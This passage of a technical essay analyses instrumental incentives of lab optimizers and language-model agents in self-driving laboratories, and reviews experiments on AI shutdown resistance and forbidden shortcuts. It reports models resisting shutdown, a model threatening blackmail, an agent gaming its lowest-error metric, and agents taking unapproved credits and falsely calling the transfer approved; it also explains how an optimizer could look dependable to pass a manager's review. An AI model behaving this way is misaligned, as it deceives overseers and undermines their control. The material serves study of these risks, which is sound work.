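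Despite its name, this model is not a bandit in the sense that the second premise of the bandit argument requires. But an ordinary bandit with a fixed number of rounds fits the model, with time as a resource that every arm uses at the same rate. A limit of 100 runs gives an optimizer no reason to prefer one recipe to another, since each recipe takes one run. The robot that mixed food colouring used one well per mixture, whatever the colours, so its supply of wells limited the campaign without favouring any mixture. An optimizer has an incentive to conserve a stock only when some recipes use more of it than others.

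We can measure the size of the incentive with the linear program that Badanidiyuru and colleagues use to approximate the problem. It allows fractions of a run and assumes every run yields exactly its average result. Its solution also gives a value for each resource, which is roughly how much one more unit would add to the total. With many runs left, a unit of catalyst is worth 0.6 grams because it allows one more weak run. The strong recipe yields 1.0 gram but uses catalyst worth 1.8 grams. With four runs left, a unit is worth 0.2 grams (two more units would raise the best total from 2.8 to 3.2 grams), and with one run left it is worth nothing.

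One of their algorithms keeps running estimates of these prices and plays the arm that offers the most reward for the cost of what it uses. It can therefore save catalyst for later without simulating any later runs. Its guarantee is meant for large budgets. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about

√(*m* · OPT) + OPT · √(*m*/*B*),

where *m* is the number of arms, OPT is the best achievable expected total and *B* is the smallest budget. For two recipes and six units of catalyst, this expression exceeds the entire 3.6 grams, so it guarantees nothing.

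### Experiments with different costs

Experimenters looking for the best single result may not know beforehand what each experiment will cost. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as an MDP whose state is the list of all results and costs so far. The campaign ends when the budget runs out, so its length depends on which experiments the optimizer chooses. *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) uses an MDP with a limit on total cost, and points out that a materials laboratory could set a separate budget for each ingredient.

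A common shortcut is to divide expected improvement by cost. The same idea works for the catalyst, where the weak recipe yields 0.6 grams per unit and the strong one 0.33. But those yields add up, whereas in a search for the best result only the best one counts. Suppose a laboratory has €1,000. One experiment costs €1,000 and would raise the best yield by 40 points. Another 100 experiments cost €10 each, and each has an even chance of reaching the same level, 2 points above the current best. The expected improvement per euro is initially 0.1 points for the cheap experiments and 0.04 for the expensive one. The optimizer therefore runs a cheap one first, after which the laboratory can no longer afford the expensive one, and the campaign improves the best yield by at most 2 points.

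Astudillo and colleagues prove that both this rule and plain expected improvement can do worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor. Plain expected improvement ignores cost, so it may spend the whole budget on one experiment that is only slightly more promising than many cheap ones. Lee and colleagues illustrate the same loss of options with a small search problem. A greedy method spends its budget elsewhere until too little remains to test near the optimum, while a method that plans ahead tests there in time.

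Astudillo and colleagues' own rule looks up to four experiments ahead. It compared well with the simpler rules on four artificial functions and four practical tasks. The simpler rule that did worst varied from task to task. The slowest version of their rule took an average of 42 seconds to 7 minutes per decision, depending on the task, while the simpler rules took 1 to 30 seconds. The extra time matters little when a single evaluation takes hours, as it did in one task. However, none of the tasks involved a chemical laboratory. Three of the practical tasks concerned tuning machine-learning models, and the fourth concerned a robot pushing an object.

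### Ordering more

So far the optimizer can only ration its supplies. Suppose it has 20 runs and can also restock. Restocking takes up one run, yields nothing and adds six units of catalyst.

If an objective gives every completed run of a recipe a positive payoff and idle runs nothing, the best plan includes restocking. Without restocking, six units allow at most six runs, so at least 14 of the 20 are idle. The optimizer can take the best plan that doesn't restock, use one idle run to restock and another to run a recipe, and get a higher total. This holds whether the payoff is yield, purity or the blueness of the product. It fails for objectives that subtract more for the catalyst than it adds, or that penalize its use.

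Whether conserving catalyst is worthwhile depends much more on the objective. If the weak recipe yielded 0.3 grams instead of 0.6, six runs of it would produce 1.8 grams, and running the strong one twice would be better. If we draw the two payoffs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the weak recipe is the better use of six units in five cases out of six. But in three of those five it also has the higher payoff per run. That leaves only a third of all draws in which the optimizer has a reason to accept a lower payoff now to save catalyst.

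With the original yields, restocking raises the best total from 3.6 to 14.0 grams and makes the strong recipe better than the weak one. Each delivery allows two strong runs, so the optimizer can restock six times and run the strong recipe 14 times. With only the weak recipe, the best total would be 10.8 grams. The value of a unit of catalyst falls from 0.6 grams to about 0.11, so an optimizer that can order more has much less reason to conserve it.

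Kumar and Kleinberg (2022), in *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, add restocking to the knapsack model. Their model includes a "null arm" that pays nothing and on average increases every stock, and the agent must play it whenever any stock falls below one unit. They say explicitly that if the agent knows the distributions, the model is an MDP with the stocks as its state. When there is one resource and the best plan combines restocking with an arm that uses the stock up, their policy restocks whenever the stock is below

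*c* · log(*T* − *t*),

where *T* − *t* is the number of rounds left. The agent keeps a large reserve early on and uses it up towards the end. Its expected loss compared with the linear program stays below a constant however long the campaign lasts.

The general form of this rule is more useful to a laboratory than its constants. The proof requires *c* to be at least 6/δ², where δ is the smallest average change that any arm makes to a stock. For 100 runs and δ = 0.5, the first threshold is about 110 units. No arm in the model can add more than one unit per round, so even restocking on every run would not reach that threshold.

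For a sense of what restocking is worth in the worst case, we can use a result from Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*. They let an adversary choose the rewards and the resource use in every round. Suppose the agent starts with ρ units per round of the campaign, and can always gain at least β units by spending a round on restocking. Apart from error terms, their algorithm earns at least a share

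(β + ρ)/(1 + β)

of what the best fixed choice would earn with unlimited resources. If ρ = 0.1, the share is 10% without restocking and 40% with β = 0.5.

All of this assumes that the system can restock. *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization* notes that automated laboratories typically buy all the substrates, catalysts, additives and solvents before experiments begin. The software then chooses among materials already in stock. A delivery would be just as useful as before, but the software cannot order one.

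### Going broke

An agent may also have a reason to avoid breakdown, which is different from making supplies last. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a bandit whose rewards can be negative. The agent starts with a budget *B*, each reward or loss changes it, and the process stops if the budget reaches zero. For instance, an ethics committee could decide in advance how much harm to patients would end a medical trial.

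Suppose a laboratory pays for its runs from an account that holds €1,000. A cautious recipe always earns €100. A bold recipe earns €1,000 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses €1,000, for an average gain of €400. If the laboratory runs the bold recipe from the start, it will eventually go broke with probability 3/7, or 43%. If it runs the cautious recipe once first, the account can survive an initial loss, and the probability falls to (3/7)², or 18%. The cautious run costs €300 in expected earnings, which is small compared with the roughly €40,000 that 100 bold runs would earn.

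An agent that doesn't know the odds has a harder problem, because it may run out of budget while learning which arms are good. Riou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep its regret small relative to the length of the campaign on every such problem, so they look for algorithms that can't be improved for one set of arms without becoming worse for another.

The early rounds of an ordinary bandit are the natural time to explore, but an agent whose budget can run out has to rely on arms that seem good from the beginning. If the budget is larger than any possible total loss, ruin is impossible and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit, so a sponsor who covers all losses would remove the incentive to avoid early exploration. Riou and colleagues also object that Kumar and Kleinberg's null arm removes the risk of running out, and that most of the applications they have in mind have nothing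 like it. For example, pausing a medical trial does not restore its patients' health.

### Settings that are slow to change

A chemical flow reactor pumps its ingredients through a tube, and operators must change the flow gradually to avoid disturbing the measurements, so the current setting limits which settings can come next. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Shafei and colleagues, 2024) treats the current setting as the state, with known rules for which settings can follow it. The method plans a whole route through the settings that helps distinguish the remaining candidates for the optimum.

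The information gained from a route depends on which settings it visits, not on their order. The program can therefore optimize how often it visits each setting instead of comparing complete routes. In experiments, it planned more than 100 steps ahead, whereas methods that include every past result in the state usually look fewer than three steps ahead.

The main test was a benchmark based on Knorr pyrazole synthesis. Speeding up the flow can make readings inaccurate, so the program could only slow it down or leave it unchanged. The residence time (how long the ingredients stay in the tube) could therefore never decrease within a ten-step episode. After each episode, the reactor returned to its starting settings. Over ten episodes, the new method did better than a greedy rule and a weaker planner based on expected improvement.

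Here an agent can have a reason to keep options open. If there are five residence times and the agent can move directly to any longer one, its POWER under uniform rewards is 5/6 at the shortest and ½ at the longest. Lengthening the residence time too soon limits the agent's later options, as choosing the narrow permanent liner does, but only until the episode ends.

In another test, tuning a simplified simulation of a free-electron laser, any setting could follow any other, but larger moves produced noisier readings. The variance of a reading was

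σ² = *s*(1 + *w* · distance moved).

If *w* times the distance is 3, a reading has four times the usual variance. But the variance returns to normal if the program stays where it is for one more step, so a large move uses about one extra step and rules out no later options.

In a third test, the method planned a boat's route to search for pollution in a lake. The boat had to finish each trip of 50 measurements at a port for maintenance. Folch and colleagues made this a constraint on the route, so the program didn't have to learn that a maintained boat collects more data. The method correctly identified the most polluted place by the second trip in about half of the runs.

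### A droplet with a history

When a synthesis has several steps, the material carries the state. AlphaFlow (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) is a self-driving laboratory that works on one 10-microlitre droplet at a time. The droplet contains quantum dots, semiconductor particles a few nanometres across. The aim was to grow a cadmium sulphide shell around each particle by injecting reagents in a suitable order.

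There were four possible injections: a stabilizer, a sulphide, a cadmium compound and a washing solvent. With 20 injections per droplet, there are more than 10¹² possible sequences. The reinforcement learning agent's state was the last four injections, which Volk and colleagues describe as a simplification, since earlier ones could also matter. Before each injection, the software did the following:

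1. A set of neural networks predicted the reward from each possible injection, based on how the droplet absorbed and emitted light.
2. A second model estimated the probability that the droplet would remain usable.
3. The agent simulated sequences of four injections, multiplying later rewards by the probability that the droplet would last until then.
4. It chose the first injection of a promising sequence, with a bonus for uncertainty.

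The droplet's chance of survival therefore acts like a discount on future rewards. If each injection leaves the droplet usable with probability 0.9, a reward four injections ahead counts for about 66% of its full value. The agent has a reason to avoid ruining the droplet, because a ruined droplet is discarded and earns no further reward.

The campaign began with every possible sequence of three injections, and 45% of them ruined the droplet. After 140 droplets and 920 injections, the agent had found a repeating cycle of five injections, two fewer than in the conventional method. After six cycles, the wavelength of light that the particles absorbed had shifted 26 nanometres further than with the conventional sequence, and the particles emitted 450% more light. A second campaign adjusted the volume and duration of each injection. The agent sometimes accepted lower quality at one step to reach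 higher quality later.

This required looking ahead. The first injection of stabilizer had almost no visible effect on the immediate reward, but the amount injected could determine whether the droplet survived two or three injections later. An agent that considered only the next measurement would have had no basis for choosing that amount.

However, the incentive to protect a droplet is small and ends with that droplet, because the next one starts afresh and the agent can only choose injections for the current one. The laboratory automatically refills its syringes and washes the reactor. The agent would lose by running out of reagents, but it never has to decide whether to restock.

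### Wear and fouling

Even when each experiment uses a new droplet or recipe, some physical conditions carry over from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues describe instruments that drift, reagents that age and materials that clog equipment, and they let the set of feasible experiments depend on the entire history. Often nobody can measure the relevant condition directly. The state in *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in self-driving laboratories, explicitly includes equipment condition, material stocks and the progress of the current procedure.

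Suppose recipe D in the five-recipe reactor leaves a deposit that lowers the yield of every later run by half a percentage point. Each run of D adds another such deposit, and no other recipe leaves one. D yields three points more than A on the current run, but early in the campaign its deposit lowers the yields of later runs by far more than three points in total.

| Plan for 100 runs | Total yield (percentage points) |
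|---|---|
| D every time | 4,925 |
| A every time | 7,100 |
| A 94 times, then D 6 times | 7,110.5 |

Protecting the reactor is therefore worth more than 2,000 points. Even if the optimizer could clean the reactor by giving up one run, using D for most of the campaign wouldn't make sense, because the average yield with cleaning at the best intervals would be only about 66% per run, compared with 71% for A.

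An ordinary experiment optimizer might never discover this. After 20 runs of D, the deposit has lowered every recipe's yield by ten points, so D yields 64% and A yields 61%. Further direct comparisons would still favor D. The optimizer could detect the deposit's effect only by comparing whole campaigns, or by comparing the same recipe in a clean and a dirty reactor.

If no cleaning method could remove the deposit, running D would be irreversible, like fitting a permanent liner, and would affect every later campaign. An optimizer that maximizes the yield of one campaign would not count those later losses, so it would still run D at the end.

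### Testing one recipe after different histories

A laboratory can check for physical state without knowing much about its optimizer. It keeps one recipe fixed, varies what comes before it, and looks for changes in the results or in the runs that are possible afterwards. For the reactor, this could go as follows:

1. Clean the reactor and run recipe A ten times.
2. Clean it again, run D 20 times, and then run A another ten times.
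3. As a control, clean the reactor, leave it idle for as long as the D runs took, and repeat the ten runs of A.
4. Compare the average yields, their spread, the remaining stocks, and the list of permitted runs.

If individual yields have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.3. This comparison would clearly reveal the ten points lost to 20 runs of D but not the half point lost to a single run, so the test should use long histories.

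The idle control separates the effects of the optimizer's choices from those of time. In Volk and colleagues' experiments, the age of the solution mattered. With quantum dots that they had kept in diluted solution for weeks, the conventional sequence stopped growing the shell after three cycles. With a solution less than two days old, neither sequence stopped within six cycles. If the solution ages at the same rate whatever the agent does, ageing may be a reason to run important experiments early, but not to favour one recipe in order to preserve the solution.

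Comparing averages alone would miss several kinds of state. In the laser simulation, a large move affects the spread of the readings but not their average. In the SafeOpt reactor, the list of permitted temperatures depends on earlier experiments, but the yield at 110 °C does not. The weak catalyst recipe yields 0.6 grams whether six units are left or one, so the laboratory would notice the stock falling only by checking it or continuing until it ran out.

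Rare events are harder to detect. If each run of D has a 5% chance of tripping the cut-out, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will all pass. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one trip. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence against occasional breakdowns, although it is good evidence against large, regular effects.

### What resets and fixed lists remove

If the test finds an effect, the laboratory can reset the equipment more often. In the example with the deposit, suppose technicians clean the reactor after every ten runs. The best plan is then to run A four times and then D six times in each block, for a total of 7,205 points over the campaign. Running D every time yields 7,175, so the benefit of protecting the reactor falls from more than 2,000 points to 30. Cleaning after every run would remove that benefit, and the best plan would be to run D every time, for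 a total of 7,400.

A reset removes an incentive only for the parts of the state that it restores:

| Reset | What it restores | What may still carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New droplet | The sample | Ageing or depletion of the reagents |
| Cleaning the reactor | The surface | Corrosion and mechanical wear |
| Returning to the starting settings | The range of possible next settings | The time already used |
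| Refilling the catalyst | The working stock | A smaller reserve or budget |

Who decides when to reset the reactor also matters. The optimizer's choice of recipe doesn't affect cleaning done on a fixed schedule, but if technicians clean the reactor only after a poor run, the optimizer could gain by producing one.

A fixed list of actions limits what the optimizer can do to secure catalyst or a working reactor, without changing the value of either. If the list contains only recipes, the optimizer cannot order catalyst, cancel maintenance or disable a cut-out. It can still conserve catalyst or avoid a breakdown by choosing different recipes. The entries also have to be chosen carefully, since a fixed list could include "order catalyst".

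Limits that depend on the state can prevent accidents but also create a reason to keep options open. *Safe-SDL* proposes a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For a heater with a limit of 100 °C, such a filter might allow the temperature to rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining margin. That permits 4 degrees per minute at 60 °C, but only 1 at 90 °C. A program that expects to need rapid heating later would benefit from keeping the heater cooler now. This is harmless in a heater, but it means that earlier commands affect which later ones are permitted, unlike with a fixed list.

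*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a real system with limits that the agent cannot change. The agent interprets results and selects the next measurements for a chemical screen, but it works only within a campaign that a researcher has approved and has no direct access to the instrument. In a physical screen of oxidants, it found the best oxidant and the best amount, and it detected failed sample transfers. In replays of the recorded data with a tight limit on injections, it prioritized informative samples. Once the limit was high enough, it also reached the best condition sooner than a random order would on average. The limit gives the agent a reason to use injections carefully, but the agent has no action that would get it more of them.

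## People and language-model agents around the optimizer

People usually set such limits, and they may change them after seeing the results. A manager may extend a promising campaign, stop a disappointing one or pay for a better detector. Earlier results then affect which experiments the laboratory can run, even if every run leaves the reactor clean and the stocks full. An experiment optimizer rarely has a variable for these decisions.

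### A review after ten runs

Suppose a reactor has a familiar recipe that always yields 71% and an untried one whose yield is either 90%, with probability 0.2, or 40%. The manager has approved ten runs and will approve another 90 if the first ten average at least 70%. If the optimizer tries the new recipe, it uses the better of the two from then on.

| Plan | Expected total (percentage points) |
|---|---|
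| Try the new recipe on run 1 | 2,343 |
| Never try it | 7,100 |
| Try it on run 11, after the review | 7,417 |

If one of the first ten runs is poor, their average falls to 67.9% and the manager stops the campaign. The best plan is therefore to look dependable until the review and explore afterwards. Without a review, the best plan would be to try the new recipe immediately, which has an expected total of 7,455.

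The optimizer gains from passing the manager's review only if its objective counts the 90 runs that the manager controls and the manager's decision depends on the results. If the optimizer maximizes only the total of the first ten runs, it should try the new recipe at once, for an expected 723 points instead of 710. The food-colouring campaigns always had 48 mixtures, so good results could not have lengthened them.

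An ordinary optimizer would not act on this incentive. Expected improvement gives the new recipe a score of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 and the familiar one a score of 0, so the optimizer tries the new recipe at once and probably loses the other 90 runs. To wait, it would need a model of the manager's rule and a plan that extends beyond run 10. Tuning the optimizer across many campaigns and keeping the versions that won extensions can also favour waiting, even in short-sighted software. To pass the review, the optimizer would only have to try the recipes in a different order.

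Other actions would give the system more influence. If the manager judges a campaign by its best single result, the system can raise that result by repeating a recipe. When a recipe's results have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 4.6 points above the recipe's average. A system that writes the progress report can also choose which results to include, and one that processes the data can decide which measurements count as failures.

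### The optimizer as a tool

In some newer laboratories, a language-model agent does part of the manager's work. The agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. Chen and colleagues suggest using the model as a high-level controller that proposes plans, which structured tools then check and execute. An experiment optimizer can be one of these tools.

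Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, describe a system built this way. A coordinating agent interprets a scientist's request, a second agent writes a program for the campaign, and a separate service carries out the Bayesian optimization. The layers make different decisions:

| Layer | What it decides | What it can change for later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition function | The next experiment from a given list | The data |
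| Campaign program | When to submit, retry or pause | The data and the progress of the campaign |
| Language-model agents | The list of experiments, the objective, which data to keep | What the optimizer works with next |
| Operators | Approvals, budget, chemicals, hardware | What all the other layers can do |

The acquisition function selects an experiment from the list it is given, and its selection doesn't change that list. If the equipment also carries no state from one run to the next, the optimizer's task is a bandit problem. But the layer above the optimizer may already have a state. In one chemistry campaign, the agent ran a supervisor program that would halt the experiments after five consecutive results with no detectable product, since such a streak might mean that an instrument had failed. After four such results, a planner that valued later runs would have a reason to choose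 a dependable experiment next, to avoid a halt. The surrogate has no variable for the length of the streak, so the optimizer can't take it into account.

The agent can also change the list of candidates. In a computer search for molecules that could be used in organic lasers, it started with 360 of 462,672 possible candidates. After 16 successful evaluations, it expanded the list to 2,592, choosing building blocks similar to those in the best candidates. The operator controlled the budget and decided whether to expand the list. The optimizer had a fixed list in each stage, but the agent's options in the second stage depended on the results of the first.

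The five-recipe reactor shows how the agent's incentives differ from the optimizer's. Suppose the agent can ask a technician to load the ingredients for a sixth recipe, F, which yields 80%. Loading them takes as long as five runs. If *n* runs remain, asking gives a total yield of 80(*n* − 5), while continuing with D gives 74*n*. The agent should therefore ask if at least 67 runs remain. The optimizer it calls faces a bandit problem whether the list has five recipes or six, so a safety review of the optimizer alone would miss the agent's reason to enlarge the list.

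### Three laboratories with agents

Möller and colleagues tested their system on two physical platforms. On the first, the agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle within 1° of 65°. The operator approved the experiments in small increments. The campaign program recorded every failed evaluation as 180°. The first failure was a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare. The false reading made high ethanol content look bad, so the optimizer's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Two later measurements, close to the best mixtures found, failed because a light had shifted, and the program recorded these as 180° too.

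The agent eventually identified the problem. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results and treated failures as missing data. A single line in the agents' program had influenced many later experiments, although the droplets had no effect on one another. When the operator allowed one last experiment, the agent chose it directly and reached 67.8°, down from 71.4° at the start. It concluded that the two ingredients probably could not reach 65° and recommended changing them.

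On the second platform, the agent raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30.0% to 58.8% over 23 valid experiments in five days. A campaign directed by people reached 70.9% in 50 experiments. The agent's campaign cost 13% less in total and used less than half as much starting material. The operator had first asked for environmentally friendlier conditions as well as a high yield. The agent wrote the formula that scored environmental friendliness, so at this level it partly chose even the objective.

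Qin and colleagues gave their agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, much less freedom. It could run Python code in a sandbox and propose the next mixture of food colouring, but it had no web access and could not see data from earlier campaigns. The prompt called the inputs *x* and the outputs *y*, so the agent didn't know that the task involved colour. It matched every target sooner than the Bayesian optimizer had. Its sandbox included Bayesian optimization software, but the agent fitted simpler curves instead.

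After it had matched a target, the agent spent many of its remaining runs on nearly identical mixtures, so that favourable noise might give a lower recorded error. For the third target, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. A manager who judged the campaign by its lowest recorded error would have overestimated how closely the mixture matched the target. The agent's own problem was also close to a bandit, because it could not add a dye, lengthen the campaign or affect the next one.

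The largest of the three projects connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein with cell extract instead of living cells. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates. The cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier method, although Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract during the project.

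GPT-5 could submit designs for plates of reactions, and a validation program rejected designs that the laboratory could not run. Staff wrote the robots' instructions. One design reduced the required amount of a buffer solution to make room for other reagents, and overfilled the wells. Smith and colleagues regard this as an error and changed the validation program to prevent it. Until then, the agent could take more actions than the staff had intended. Such mistakes affected only two of the 480 plates from the six rounds.

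GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries. Those about inconsistent measurements led staff to change several stock solutions. It suggested so many additional reagents that staff asked it to rank them and then bought the ones that were commercially available. Several of these became part of the best mixtures. The agent had no tool for buying anything, but its entries led staff to expand the list of reagents it could use, which gave it more POWER in the formal sense. The task of lowering costs is enough to explain the suggestions, and staff welcomed them.

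| Laboratory | Actions open to the agent | Effects that persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Contact angles and flow chemistry | Define the search and its objective; write and run code; retry, pause or restart; propose experiments; read instrument records | Data carried into new campaigns, program files, technical notes for later tasks |
| Food colouring | Run Python; propose a mixture | The conversation, notes and measurements of one campaign; used wells |
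| Protein synthesis | Submit plate designs; write notebook entries; use the internet and a computer from the fourth round | Data, a longer list of reagents, changed stock solutions |

### Experiments with stop requests

None of these projects tested whether the agent would accept being switched off. The formal results can show that a planner would gain from staying on, but whether a language model acts on that gain has to be tested empirically.

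In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

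*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a team in Google DeepMind's interpretability group, examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same set-up. It traced the model's resistance to shutdown to a mistaken attempt to finish what the model treated as its main task. The resistance vanished when the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished when the team told models that a more capable system would replace them. That result is hard to reconcile with a general aim of survival.

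It fits a narrower kind of instrumental reasoning, in which an agent resists being turned off because it couldn't then solve its remaining maths problems. The difference matters for predicting what an agent will do when it has no task, but matters less to an operator whose agent has a task and ignores a request to stop.

Thorstad also objects that the experiment involved one harmless task and that most of the trouble came from one model. Another well-known experiment, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, involved serious harm. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario offered harmful action as the only way to preserve the model's goal. The review rates the evidence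 for self-preservation as weakly positive.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much broader test. It inserted stop requests into records of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The records came from two sets of programming and computer tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real sessions with software developers. The study used six kinds of request at ten points in each record. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

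The rate differed widely between models. On Terminal-Bench 2, it was 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, and 0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In separate runs without the signature check, the rates were 47.5% and 23.0%. An agent can be right to refuse an unsigned request, since the request may come from an attacker. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in the files that agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

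Some models still failed to comply after a signature check had confirmed the shutdown request, and these cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions. The models' most common reason in those sessions, given in 26% of the failures, was that the task came first. In one benchmark test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Some of the failures look more like confusion. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

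This test is broad enough to answer part of Thorstad's objection about relying on a single task, but its low rates of resistance support his doubt that resistance is widespread. It measures whether a model complies, not whether it could prevent a shutdown. A laboratory can ensure that operators are able to stop the agent, whatever it replies, by letting them cut off its access to the equipment.

### Experiments with forbidden shortcuts

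There is less evidence about gathering resources. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten tasks in each session. They counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task required. Across 2,800 tasks, their corrected estimates of how often each model sought power ranged from 0% to about 5%. Cheating on the tests that scored the tasks and resistance to changes of goal were more pronounced.

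Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the incentive, which makes their results easier to compare with the theory. In each of seven office and computing tasks, an agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as moving another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs.

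| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but whether the shortcut helped did, as one would expect if the models took it as a means to an end. The end was always the assigned task, so the results don't show that models with many different goals converge on the same means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users. The tasks were short and had no lasting consequences outside the sandbox. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents in another evaluation had acted on computer systems outside their assigned task.

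In one of the blocked tasks, a cloud service was 500 credits short. The model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash made an unauthorized transfer and then described it as a "finance-approved credit transfer", so a manager who relied on that report would have had no reason to intervene.

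A laboratory can unintentionally block the official route by setting a target that its materials can't reach. The agent looking for a 65° contact angle had such a target, and it reported that the target was probably out of reach. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and an operator approved each step. The available shortcuts also matter, because an agent that can edit the analysis code or order chemicals has more ways to reach an otherwise unreachable target than one that can only propose mixtures.

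Simple changes to the instructions made shortcuts less common in the office tasks. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took it in 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well. A laboratory could give its agent a similar command for reporting that a campaign cannot meet its target with the materials it has.
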